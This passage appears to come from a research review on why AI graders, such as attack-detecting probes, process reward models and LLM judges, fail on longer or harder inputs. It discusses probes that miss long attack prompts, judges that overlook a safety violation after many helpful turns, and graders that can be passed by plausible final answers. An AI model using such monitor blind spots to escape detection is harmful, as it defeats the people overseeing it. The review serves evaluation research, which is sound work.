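Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts. This required 22 times the computing resources of training on short prompts, because the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. The probe's overall test error was 2.38%. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced a probe design that had an error of 2.53% when trained only on short prompts.

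These two figures are averages over all the test sets that weight false alarms heavily, so they don't show the larger difference on long attacks. The probe trained on short prompts missed 4.8% of long attacks, and the one trained on long prompts missed 1.3%. It is unclear whether the automated search used long attacks. The paper lists long harmless prompts among the data that the search left out, but doesn't mention long attacks.

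The redesign worked because its designers knew in advance how the long inputs would differ from the short ones and built the right rule into the probe. Training on short prompts could not have taught the probe to use a maximum instead of an average, since both do well on short prompts. The redesign does not show how a developer would fix a grader whose intended rule is harder to state than "flag any harmful part".

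### A filter that discarded long solutions

Developers can also introduce a length shift by accident when they prepare the training data. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of grader on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and medicine. Two were outcome reward models and two were process reward models. In each pair, one only output a score and the other wrote a rationale before its verdict.

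The process reward model that wrote rationales did well on mathematics but did worst of the four models across the 14 subjects, where the outcome reward model that wrote rationales did best. Lee and colleagues trace part of the process model's decline to a filter on its training data.

A language model wrote the training rationales, and the filter kept only those that agreed with the known labels. An outcome reward model's rationale had to match only the final answer's label, while a process reward model's rationale had to match the label of every step up to the first error. If the language model agreed with each step's label 95% of the time, the filter would keep 77% of the process reward model's rationales for correct 5-step solutions but only 36% for correct 20-step ones.

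The filter kept 171,780 rationales for the outcome model and 94,156 for the process model. The process model's remaining solutions were too short to match the test set. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average amount by which the lengths would have to change to match those in the test set. The mismatch was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 for the outcome model's data and 3.1 for the process model's. In mathematics, the filter instead brought the process model's data closer to the test set.

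The process model also improved answers least in the subjects where the mismatch was greatest, with a correlation of −0.63. The correlation was weak for the other three graders. This is suggestive, but it rests on 14 subjects that also differ in difficulty and label reliability. A stronger test would remove the same number of rationales at random and check whether the decline disappeared.

The same preparation may have introduced a second shift. Test solutions continued to the end, but a training solution with an error ended at its first wrong step, so any wrong step in the training data was the last one. A grader could fit those data by checking only the last step and approving all the others. Lee and colleagues don't test for this shortcut.

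The filter can't explain everything, because the process reward model without rationales was trained on unfiltered solutions whose lengths closely matched the test set, and its verdicts also got worse on longer solutions relative to those of the outcome models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the mean squared error in the logarithm of a process reward model's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while their corresponding bound for outcome models doesn't grow with length. However, the theorem assumes much of the result for outcome models by assuming that the variance of their error has a limit that doesn't depend on length.

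### From school problems to olympiads

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of graders on harder problems. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from four sources: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (problems up to olympiad level). For each solution, a grader has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. At least three human experts had to agree on the right answer.

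The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the grader correctly identifies the faulty step and the share of correct solutions that it passes. A grader that passes everything therefore scores zero. The next table gives F1 for five process reward models. The first three results come from the original test, and the last two come from a later paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

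| Process reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen trained on PRM800K, 7 billion | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |

The third model is the clearest case of a known shift between training and test problems. It was trained on PRM800K, a set of solutions to MATH problems in which people marked each step, so its training included no problems from the olympiad collections. Its score fell from 62.6 on MATH to 44.3 on Omni-MATH. The two later models did much better on hard problems, but they were trained on about 500,000 problems whose difficulty the paper doesn't describe, so their training may have included harder problems.

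Any checker is likely to do somewhat worse on the hard problems, which the experts also found difficult, even with reference solutions. The first three experts agreed on 67% of faulty solutions in GSM8K but only 48% in Omni-MATH, so the labels for hard problems are probably less reliable.

Harder problems also had longer solutions. Correct solutions averaged 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH, and faulty ones averaged 5.3 and 8.6. Looking at the two accuracies separately helps show whether length could explain the decline. Zhang and colleagues report both for four versions of one 7-billion-parameter grader, which differed only in their training data.

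| Source of the step labels | GSM8K errors found | GSM8K correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH errors found | Omni-MATH correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 46.4% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Sampled continuations (new data) | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge (same new solutions) | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People (PRM800K) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

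The grader in the second row passed 91.2% of correct solutions averaging 5.1 steps, but only 54.4% of those averaging 7.4 steps. If it made independent false rejections at a constant rate per step, it would have passed about 87% of the longer solutions. By the same calculation, the grader trained on human labels should have passed about 93%, but it passed 86.3%. These estimates are approximate because they use average lengths, but the first grader's gap is far too large for the extra steps to explain.

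Length explains even less of the drop in errors found. A grader can locate the first error without judging the steps after it, and the first errors on hard problems typically came only a step or two later than on easy ones. The decline on this test therefore comes mostly from difficulty, or from something that changes with it, such as notation or the kind of argument.

The table also shows two different ways of failing. The grader in the first row passed 95% of correct solutions on Omni-MATH but found only 4% of the errors, so it must have accepted most faulty work. The second grader found few errors and also rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. A developer could not tell from their Omni-MATH F1 scores, 7.7 and 19.8, that the first grader was too lenient and the second often made both kinds of error.

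The second and third graders were trained on the same 860,000 solutions with only the labels changed, so the labels must account for much of the difference on hard problems. The model that samples the continuations probably fails more often on hard problems, even from correct steps, so a grader trained on the resulting labels might reject more correct steps as problems get harder. That would fit the second grader's false rejections, but not the first grader's leniency.

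### Evidence that graders can transfer to harder problems

Other results are more favourable. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) considers that people may be able to label solutions to easy problems but not to hard ones. It trained process reward models on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3 of the dataset's five difficulty levels, then used them to score solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5. Using such a grader to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem from a 34-billion-parameter model gave correct answers on 52.5% of MATH500, a test set of 500 MATH problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning against such a grader scored 34.0% on the same test.

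The grader was evidently useful on problems harder than those it had learned from. But these two figures don't measure its accuracy, because they also depend on the model that wrote the solutions, and MATH500 includes easy problems.

In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), Sun, Du and colleagues also report strong generalization from easier to harder problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter grader on Epic50k, a set of 50,000 automatically labelled steps from MATH solutions. It scored 20.2 on OlympiadBench and 30.0 on Omni-MATH, while a Skywork grader of the same size scored 19.3 and 19.2.

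That is a weak comparison. When Sun and colleagues trained the same base model on PRM800K, also without any olympiad problems, it scored 34.2 and 41.0. Epic50k was not especially easy either. More than half of its problems came from levels 4 and 5, and its solutions typically had about 10 steps, compared with about 5 in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. These longer, harder examples may have helped the grader on the olympiad problems.

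In the same experiment, the grader trained on PRM800K scored 55.3 on MATH and 41.0 on Omni-MATH, but only 34.0 on the grade-school problems, even though these were easier than the problems in its training data. Unfamiliarity seems to have mattered at least as much as difficulty for this grader.

### Choosing the best solution without finding the errors

The favourable results mostly concern ranking, in which a grader chooses the best of several solutions to one problem, while the unfavourable ones concern finding the first error. The same grader can do well at one task and badly at the other.

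Zhang and colleagues compared two 72-billion-parameter graders, an outcome reward model and a process reward model. Each grader chose among eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks. The outcome model picked a solution with the right answer 68.9% of the time on average, and the process model did so 69.3% of the time. But at locating errors, the outcome model had an average F1 of 38.9 and the process model 78.3. The outcome model was at a disadvantage in locating errors because it had to score unfinished solutions, whereas it usually scores complete ones.

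Among their smaller graders, the one trained on new labels from sampled continuations chose the right answer slightly more often than the one trained on human labels (65.9% against 64.9%), but it had a lower F1 (40.1 against 56.5). Neither beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

One reason is that ranking only requires the scores to be in the right order. Suppose a grader gives a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6 on an easy problem, but 0.4 and 0.2 on a hard one. It ranks the correct solution first both times, but with a pass mark of 0.7 it would reject both solutions to the hard problem. A general drop in scores on unfamiliar work therefore doesn't harm ranking within a problem, but it can make accept-or-reject verdicts wrong.

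Another reason is that a ranking test usually counts only the final answer, and a right answer doesn't guarantee right steps. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A grader can do well in a ranking test by recognizing plausible answers and ignoring the reasoning, and the test becomes less informative about the reasoning as the problems get harder.

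Zhang and colleagues found signs that some process reward models rely on the answer. In four of the models they examined, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest step score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. How developers make the labels could contribute to this. By the final step there is little or nothing left to sample, so the label depends almost entirely on whether the answer is right, while labels for earlier steps are much noisier.

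Ranking is less reliable on hard problems, where fewer candidates are right, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose a grader passes 1% of wrong solutions and 80% of right ones, and the developer picks at random from those it passes. If 10% of the candidates are right, the chosen one is right about 90% of the time. If only 0.5% are right, it is right about 29% of the time. Generating more candidates doesn't help, because the right and wrong solutions that pass increase in the same proportion.

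### Solutions that contain an error but end correctly

The solutions a grader is tested on can also differ in structure from those it was trained on. Recent language models sometimes go back and correct a mistake in their own reasoning. Process reward models usually learn from data in which every step after the first wrong one is either labeled wrong or missing, so that data can't teach them that a solution can recover from a mistake.

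Lee and colleagues tested this on the 15.3% of solutions in Zheng and colleagues' collection that have at least one wrong step but a right final answer. They counted accepting these solutions as the correct verdict. Process reward models did particularly badly, whether or not they wrote rationales. Moving from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the outcome models but made the process models worse.

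Whether this is a failure depends on what the grader is for. A test by Zhang and colleagues includes the same 521 solutions and counts a verdict as correct only if the grader finds the wrong step. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2% of the 259 solutions from Omni-MATH, and the 72-billion-parameter process reward model found it in 64.5%. A perfect process reward model would score 100% on this test and zero on Lee and colleagues' test.

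The two tests conflict because the set mixes different kinds of solution. A grader should probably accept a solution that states 7 × 8 = 54, corrects this to 56 in the next step and continues from there. But a process reward model should reject a solution that, like the earlier one for 2x + 4 = 10, reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning and never corrects the mistake.

Lee and colleagues suggest that larger process models do worse because they follow the assumption in their training data more closely. But larger models may also be better at finding errors, and so reject more of these solutions and score lower for a good reason. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to label which solutions abandon the wrong step and which still depend on it, then measure false rejections in the first group and false acceptances in the second.

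The outcome models' success on these solutions raises the opposite suspicion, that they relied only on the final answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by keeping the last step of each solution and replacing all the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The outcome models' performance dropped significantly, and it dropped more for the larger models, so their output did depend on the earlier steps. But they may not have checked the reasoning, since a grader could mark down the substituted steps merely because they are about a different problem. Changing one number in an otherwise relevant step would be a harder test.

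## Benchmarks that sort graders' accuracy by length

Outsiders don't know how long the training examples were for most graders in use, so they can't tell which test inputs are longer than any seen in training. Researchers can still collect work of many lengths, identify the errors in it, and compare a grader's accuracy on short and long items. But they don't choose the lengths, so long items may also differ from short ones in difficulty or in how many errors they contain.

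### Long chains of reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 chains of thought on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, written by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and graduates with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors. An automatic check had already selected chains likely to contain errors, so the collection isn't a fair sample of ordinary reasoning.

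The graders were 17 LLM judges and six process reward models, all from early 2025 or earlier. For each chain, the researchers computed F1 from the share of faulty sections the grader found and the share of its flags that were correct, then averaged over chains. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8, and the best process reward model scored 29.2. Current graders may well do better, so the trend with length is more informative than these scores.

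The judges did much worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models' scores changed less with length, which He and colleagues attribute to their scoring one section at a time instead of the whole chain at once. This is plausible, but the process reward models' scores were also too low to fall much. Their average F1 was about 14, and four of the six scored about 12 or less.

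F1 can also fall when a grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge finds 60% of faulty sections and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In a chain of 8 sections with 2 faulty ones, it makes 1.2 correct flags and 0.6 false ones on average, for an F1 of about 0.63. In a chain of 24 sections with 2 faulty ones, the average number of false flags rises to 2.2, and F1 drops to about 0.44. If the longer chains in DeltaBench had a smaller proportion of faulty sections, that would explain some of the judges' decline.

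### Long source documents

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on short answers that rely on long source texts. Graders received a question, a source text of up to 128,000 tokens and two answers, and had to choose the better answer. They had to check the answers against the source, so a decline in accuracy as the source gets longer reflects difficulty finding and using evidence rather than following a long argument.

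One benchmark tested four graders from 2024 and 2025, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning tasks. Each task had 150 pairs in each of seven length ranges. Below 1,000 tokens, most of the graders did well, and one was almost always right on the single-document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths.

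This collapse is surprisingly early, and 4,000 tokens is not a general limit for language models. In Kramár and colleagues' test, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a smaller share of attacks in prompts close to a million tokens than in short ones. Two features of the benchmark may have made the graders look worse than they were.

A grader can score poorly without choosing the wrong answer. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens. A grader that guessed would almost never get all 150 pairs wrong, so this one must have either chosen the wrong answer systematically or failed to give a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues found that on long inputs, graders often broke the required output format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. These are real faults, but they differ from misjudging the answers.

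Automatic metrics determined which answer was labelled as better. For summaries, the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary, so a grader that preferred an accurate summary in different words would be marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer labelled as better in only 37% of the code pairs and 38% of the safety pairs, which suggests that the labels or the format caused trouble even for a strong model.

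Tang and colleagues also compared the graders' attention with the location of the relevant passages, and conclude that the graders failed to connect the answers to those passages. To address this, they trained graders on new examples. A strong model judged two answers using only the relevant passages, and the researchers then added the irrelevant passages back until the source reached the desired length. After training on these examples and a second training stage, Qwen3-8B's average over the full benchmark rose from 31.3 to 43.9, where guessing would score 37.5. The gain fits the explanation that the graders had trouble finding evidence, but some of it may have come from learning the output format, which the training also taught.

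### Step-by-step verdicts on agents' records

An agent's record combines both difficulties, because it contains the agent's own steps and everything its tools returned. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records from five models on four sets of tasks. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89% of them before settling their differences. They could see labels suggested by three language models. A separate group that relabelled 100 records without these suggestions agreed with the final labels on 84% of steps, so any bias from the suggestions was probably small.

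The researchers prompted 20 language models to label every step. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, which were current around the start of 2026. The researchers measured step accuracy, the share of steps labelled correctly, and first-error accuracy, the share of records in which the grader identified the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 81.6% on steps and 65.8% on first errors.

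On the longest quarter of the records in each set, first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points and step accuracy by 3.8 to 13.5 points, depending on the grader. Fan and colleagues report that every model declined clearly, but that Gemini 3 Flash stayed relatively stable with extended reasoning and declined substantially without it. Extended reasoning gives a grader more sequential computation, so this difference is in the expected direction, but it comes from one pair of models. GPT-5.2's chat version beat its reasoning version on the two task sets with the longest records.

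The share of records that had failed also differed between the long records and the whole sets. The next table compares each whole set with its longer records, using counts calculated from Fan and colleagues' published percentages.

| Tasks | Records that failed, whole set | Longer records | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several lookups | 36% | 18 with at least 8 steps | 78% |
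| GAIA, research on the web | 67% | 59 with at least 8 steps | 88% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 50% | 54 with at least 16 steps | 65% |
| BFCL, calls to software tools | 59% | 31 with at least 16 steps | 35% |

In three of the sets, failing agents tended to keep trying, which made their records longer. In BFCL, a round ends as soon as the agent does anything other than call a tool, so failures often ended early.

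A change in the share of failures can produce a drop of the observed size. Suppose a grader correctly passes 95% of error-free records and finds the first error in 40% of faulty ones. If 40% of the shorter records are error-free, its first-error accuracy on them is 62%. If only 12% of the longest records are error-free, its accuracy on those is 47%. The grader loses 15 points even though its ability to judge each kind of record hasn't changed. The assumed error-free shares of 40% and 12% are close to the success rates of GAIA's shorter and longer records, although a successful record can still contain a wrong step. A higher share of failures can't explain a decline on BFCL, where the longest records were more often successful, so separate results for each set would be useful.

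A constant error rate per step would also lower first-error accuracy, because the grader has to judge all the earlier steps correctly before it reaches the first wrong one. But it would leave step accuracy unchanged, and step accuracy fell too. The labels may explain part of that drop. The labelling rule counts every step that depends on an earlier error as wrong, until the agent corrects the error or moves on. In GAIA, 63% of the steps in failed records were wrong, compared with 12% in successful ones. Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two of the stronger graders and found that both labelled too many steps as helpful. Such a grader loses step accuracy when wrong steps become more common.

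### Choosing between two records

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 graders on comparing whole records of agents' work. Each of the 1,171 pairs showed two agents handling the same request, one better than the other. The benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, covers planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and requests that the available tools can't help with. The graders included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and older reward models that output a single score. The best average accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

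Panels of language models chose the better record in each pair. Two people then judged a sample of 291 pairs and agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the category. This figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with the panels.

Wang and colleagues report that graders' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several graders did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for LLM judges, which read both records at once, and more gradually for reward models, which score one record at a time.

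The result above 32,000 tokens is probably based on very few pairs. The longest single record has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions, so only two long records together can exceed 32,000. The average record in every category has fewer than 7,000 tokens. If five pairs were that long, a judge that is normally right 70% of the time would score below 50% on them about one time in six.

Sorting the pairs by the number of turns instead of tokens gives a different picture.

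| Turns in the record | LLM judges | Reward models that output a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

When length is measured in turns, the LLM judges did better on the longest records than on the shortest, while the reward models fell almost to chance. So the choice between tokens and turns changes which kind of grader appears to do worse on long records. Part of the pattern comes from the mix of tasks. Requests that the tools can't help with average 2.2 turns, so they dominate the shortest group, and many graders did poorly on them.

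The planning tasks give a further reason to doubt that length explains the drop in accuracy. On multi-turn plans that Wang and colleagues class as easy, where records average about 3,400 tokens, GPT-5's verdicts matched the labels 64% of the time. On the hard ones, at about 6,500 tokens, they matched 46% of the time, while Qwen-Plus stayed at about 69%. It's hard to believe that two records of that size were too long for GPT-5 to process. Some of the gap could be chance, since there were only 73 hard pairs, and GPT-5 may also have judged the plans by different standards from the panels that wrote the labels.

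Wang and colleagues also describe a failure that does suggest a faulty rule. In long records, judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end if many helpful turns came before it, which would cause false acceptances in particular. This resembles the failure of the probes that averaged over a prompt and so missed a short attack in a large amount of harmless code. But Wang and colleagues only describe the error as recurrent and don't measure how its rate changes with the number of helpful turns.

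### Long recordings with the instructions swapped

A benchmark can prevent failed work from being longer than successful work by using the same recordings for both. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people write pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks and record themselves carrying out each one. Each recording is a success when shown with its own instruction and a failure when shown with the other, even though every action looks purposeful. In one example, the instruction asks for a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting the design as requested.

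After reviewers removed doubtful successes, 523 successes and 850 failures remained. The median item has 121 steps, each with a screenshot, so these recordings are far longer than those in the other agent benchmarks. When Qwen 3.6 27B was not given the instruction, it judged 98.9% of the successes and 98.9% of the failures to be successful, so the recordings alone gave almost no clue to the label.

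The main results compare ways of reading a long record, not accuracy at different lengths. A direct judge receives up to 300 screenshots and the list of actions in one request. An agentic judge uses tools to search the record and open the screenshots it selects. The table gives results for four models from the first half of 2026, on the 528 items that were hard for three other models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

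| Model and way of reading | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, agentic | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agentic | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, agentic | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, agentic | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

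GPT-5.5 gained 12 points when it could search the record, while Qwen lost 7. If finding the evidence were the only difficulty, searching should have helped both. But switching to search also changed the prompts and how screenshots were handled, and Lù and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause. The models may also differ in how well they search.

Agentic GPT-5.5 and direct Qwen differ by only 3 points in balanced accuracy but tend to make opposite errors. GPT-5.5 rejected 28% of the successes and accepted 10% of the failures, while Qwen rejected 6% and accepted 38%.

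The hard items may exaggerate the graders' weakness. Lù and colleagues chose them because three models' verdicts often disagreed with the labels, so items with mistaken labels would tend to be included. On the 683 easier items, agentic GPT-5.5 scored 92.6%. The recordings also show people working, so they contain few of the loops and stalls that lengthen failing agents' records.

### How a grader can find faults it cannot see

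A benchmark might report only recall, the share of faulty items that the grader flags. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that recall can be badly misleading. He simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent correctly handles every refund request in six steps. A program then created 300 faulty runs, each by making one change to a correct run, such as skipping the check that the customer is entitled to a refund, and replaying the rest. The fault and the original correct run are therefore known for each faulty run. The graders saw these 300 runs and 100 correct ones.

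One judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault don't change the reply, so the judge couldn't detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it tended to flag certain kinds of request. The differences in recall between the four kinds of fault came entirely from which requests they occurred in.

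Mohammadi therefore recommends what he calls paired discrimination,

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of the matching correct runs flagged).

For this judge, Δ was exactly zero on the four invisible kinds of fault. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that saw every step had an overall recall of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs, and its Δ was −0.01. When the Qwen model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the previously invisible faults and none of the correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, however, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. It was still poor at checking the reply itself, missing 82% of the runs in which the agent added an invented promise.

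The models are small and date from 2024, and every run follows the same short script, so the study provides no evidence about length. But its argument applies to any benchmark that sorts faulty items by length. If a grader becomes more likely to flag records in general as they get longer, its recall rises with length even though it gets no better at telling faulty work from sound work. If it becomes less likely to flag them, its recall and false alarm rate both fall. A benchmark can detect either change only if it also includes sound records.

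### Five explanations of a decline

At least five explanations can account for lower accuracy on longer work, and more than one may be true of the same grader. They imply different results on benchmarks and in tests where researchers put the same error into longer and longer versions of the same work.

| Explanation | What it predicts in a benchmark | What it predicts for the same error in longer work |
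|---|---|---|
| The grader learned a statistical shortcut | Errors follow the feature that the shortcut uses, even among items of equal length | The verdict changes with that feature; with averaging, the grader flags both faulty and sound versions less often |
| A constant error rate per step compounds | Accuracy on single steps stays level while verdicts on whole items get worse | The grader flags sound versions more often, at a rate predictable from short ones |
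| Longer items belong to harder problems | Short items from hard problems are difficult too | No change |
| The grader fails to find the relevant passage | Errors increase with the distance between a step and its evidence | Detection falls, but recovers if the evidence also appears beside the step |
| The share of wrong work changes with length | Accuracy on faulty and sound items, taken separately, stays level | No change |

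The explanations sometimes overlap. For example, the attention-weighted probes that missed attacks in long prompts failed to find the relevant passage because they had learned a rule that worked only at short lengths. Testing a grader on longer versions can establish how it fails, but attributing the failure to its training also requires knowing or changing what it was trained on.

The compounding predictions assume that a grader rejects work if it objects to any step. Under that rule, recall can rise as the grader gets worse. For example, suppose a grader makes independent errors at a constant rate and flags 80% of faulty versions and 10% of sound ones at 10 steps. At 100 steps, it would flag about 92% of faulty versions and 65% of sound ones. A benchmark that reported recall would show a 12-point gain, although Δ had fallen from 0.70 to 0.27.

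### A test with the same error at several lengths

Mohammadi's support desk could be extended to separate these explanations. In each faulty session, the agent would refund one customer without the required check and handle any others correctly. Sessions would have one, five or 25 customers, giving records of about 6, 30 or 150 steps. Each faulty session would have a matching sound one in which the agent makes the check. The error, the task and the share of faulty sessions would then be the same at every length.

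For each length, the researchers would record how often the grader flags the faulty sessions, identifies the faulty step, and flags the sound sessions. With 400 pairs of sessions at each length, the standard error of a change in Δ would be about 3.5 points for a grader like the one in the last example, so a 10-point fall would be distinguishable from noise. If Δ stays level but the grader does worse on long records in an ordinary benchmark, the likely cause would be harder problems or a different share of failures among those records.

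If Δ falls, a few variations would narrow down the reason:

- **Repeat the evidence.** The refund policy could appear once at the start of the session, or again just before the refund. If repeating it restores detection, the grader had trouble finding it.
- **Change the filler.** The added text could be correct work for other customers, or long tool output attached to the same few steps. If only added steps matter, compounding is more likely. If tokens matter whatever they contain, the problem is more likely to lie in how the grader handles long inputs.
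- **Move the error.** A grader that overlooks a violation after many helpful turns should do worse when the error comes at the end than when it comes at the start.
- **Keep the length and change the proportions.** Several customers could receive the same faulty refund in a session of fixed length. A grader that averages would start to object only once enough of the session was faulty, although one faulty refund should be sufficient.

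The existing benchmarks contain parts of this design. Mohammadi pairs each fault with a sound run, Lù and colleagues use the same long recordings for successes and failures, and Tang and colleagues lengthen a source text around a fixed set of relevant passages. However, in 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount while the reply stated the right one, because the program had kept the original reply. A judge that read the steps could notice the contradiction without checking the refund against the policy. A careless edit to a longer session could leave many such contradictions, making the error easier to detect as the record grew.

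## Changes that make networks hold up at greater lengths

If researchers change one thing about a network and its accuracy on longer inputs recovers, the change addressed at least part of the problem. They can conclude less if accuracy doesn't recover, because a second fault may hide the benefit. In Shintani's addition experiments, for example, correcting the hundreds digit barely raised accuracy until the lower digits were also right.

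### Writing out each state

A network trained to track a state in one pass can learn to count instead. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a scratchpad that alternates input symbols and states, so that each prediction needs only the latest state and symbol. For the string 1011, the network reads 1, odd, 0, odd, 1, even, 1 and should output "odd". It reads the correct states during training and its own earlier outputs at test time.

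The scratchpad alone did not improve results on longer strings. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can ignore the written states and keep using the same shallow computation. They therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby symbols. With both changes, transformers trained on 40 symbols kept perfect accuracy on parity and brackets up to 128 symbols, the longest length tested. Accuracy on parity also stayed perfect for 40-bit strings with unusual proportions of ones.

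This change makes the network slower, because a string of 128 symbols now takes 128 passes in sequence, whereas the shallow solution needs one. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a shortcut could be both fast and reliable.

Writing out steps doesn't always help on longer sequences, even when the model learns to use them. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on sequences of up to 32 moves in which five objects swap places. The model learned to write out the full arrangement as it went. Its final arrangement was always right at 32 moves, but only 35.6% of the time at 64 and 3.1% at 128. At 256 moves it scored 0.8%, the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements.

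One likely reason is the layout. In Liu and colleagues' format, each new symbol comes right after the latest state. A language model usually reads the whole problem before it writes any steps, so it must find each move in a list it read much earlier, and a recency bias would make that harder. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the failure of Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers, which also wrote their steps after reading the input. Graders that reason before giving a verdict also read the input first and then write their steps.

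### Changing how positions are encoded

Networks can also fail on longer inputs because the position numbers are higher than any they were trained on. Several methods from 2023 and 2024 address this. Randomized positions, from Ruoss and colleagues, label the symbols of a short training string with increasing numbers drawn from a much larger range, so that training includes high position numbers. Two other methods were designed for arithmetic. Abacus embeddings, from McLeish and colleagues, number each digit by its place within its own number. Position coupling, from Cho and colleagues, assigns the same position number to digits with the same place value in the two numbers and the answer.

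The arithmetic schemes give the network part of the rule for addition by marking which digits belong together. That limits their use elsewhere, because nobody can number the steps of an arbitrary proof or agent's record so that each step matches its evidence. They don't always work even for addition, since schemes with the same aim didn't help Shintani's networks with zero-padded sums.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests state tracking rather than arithmetic. The researchers trained small transformers to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps among five owners. These networks repeat a single layer once per swap. The researchers varied the position encoding and how the input described each swap. An answer counts as correct only if it places all five balls with the right owner, and the figures are averages of three runs.

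| Each swap appears as | Position encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence of several tokens | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A sentence of several tokens | Absolute | 100% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A single token | None | 100% | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| A single token | Absolute | 100% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

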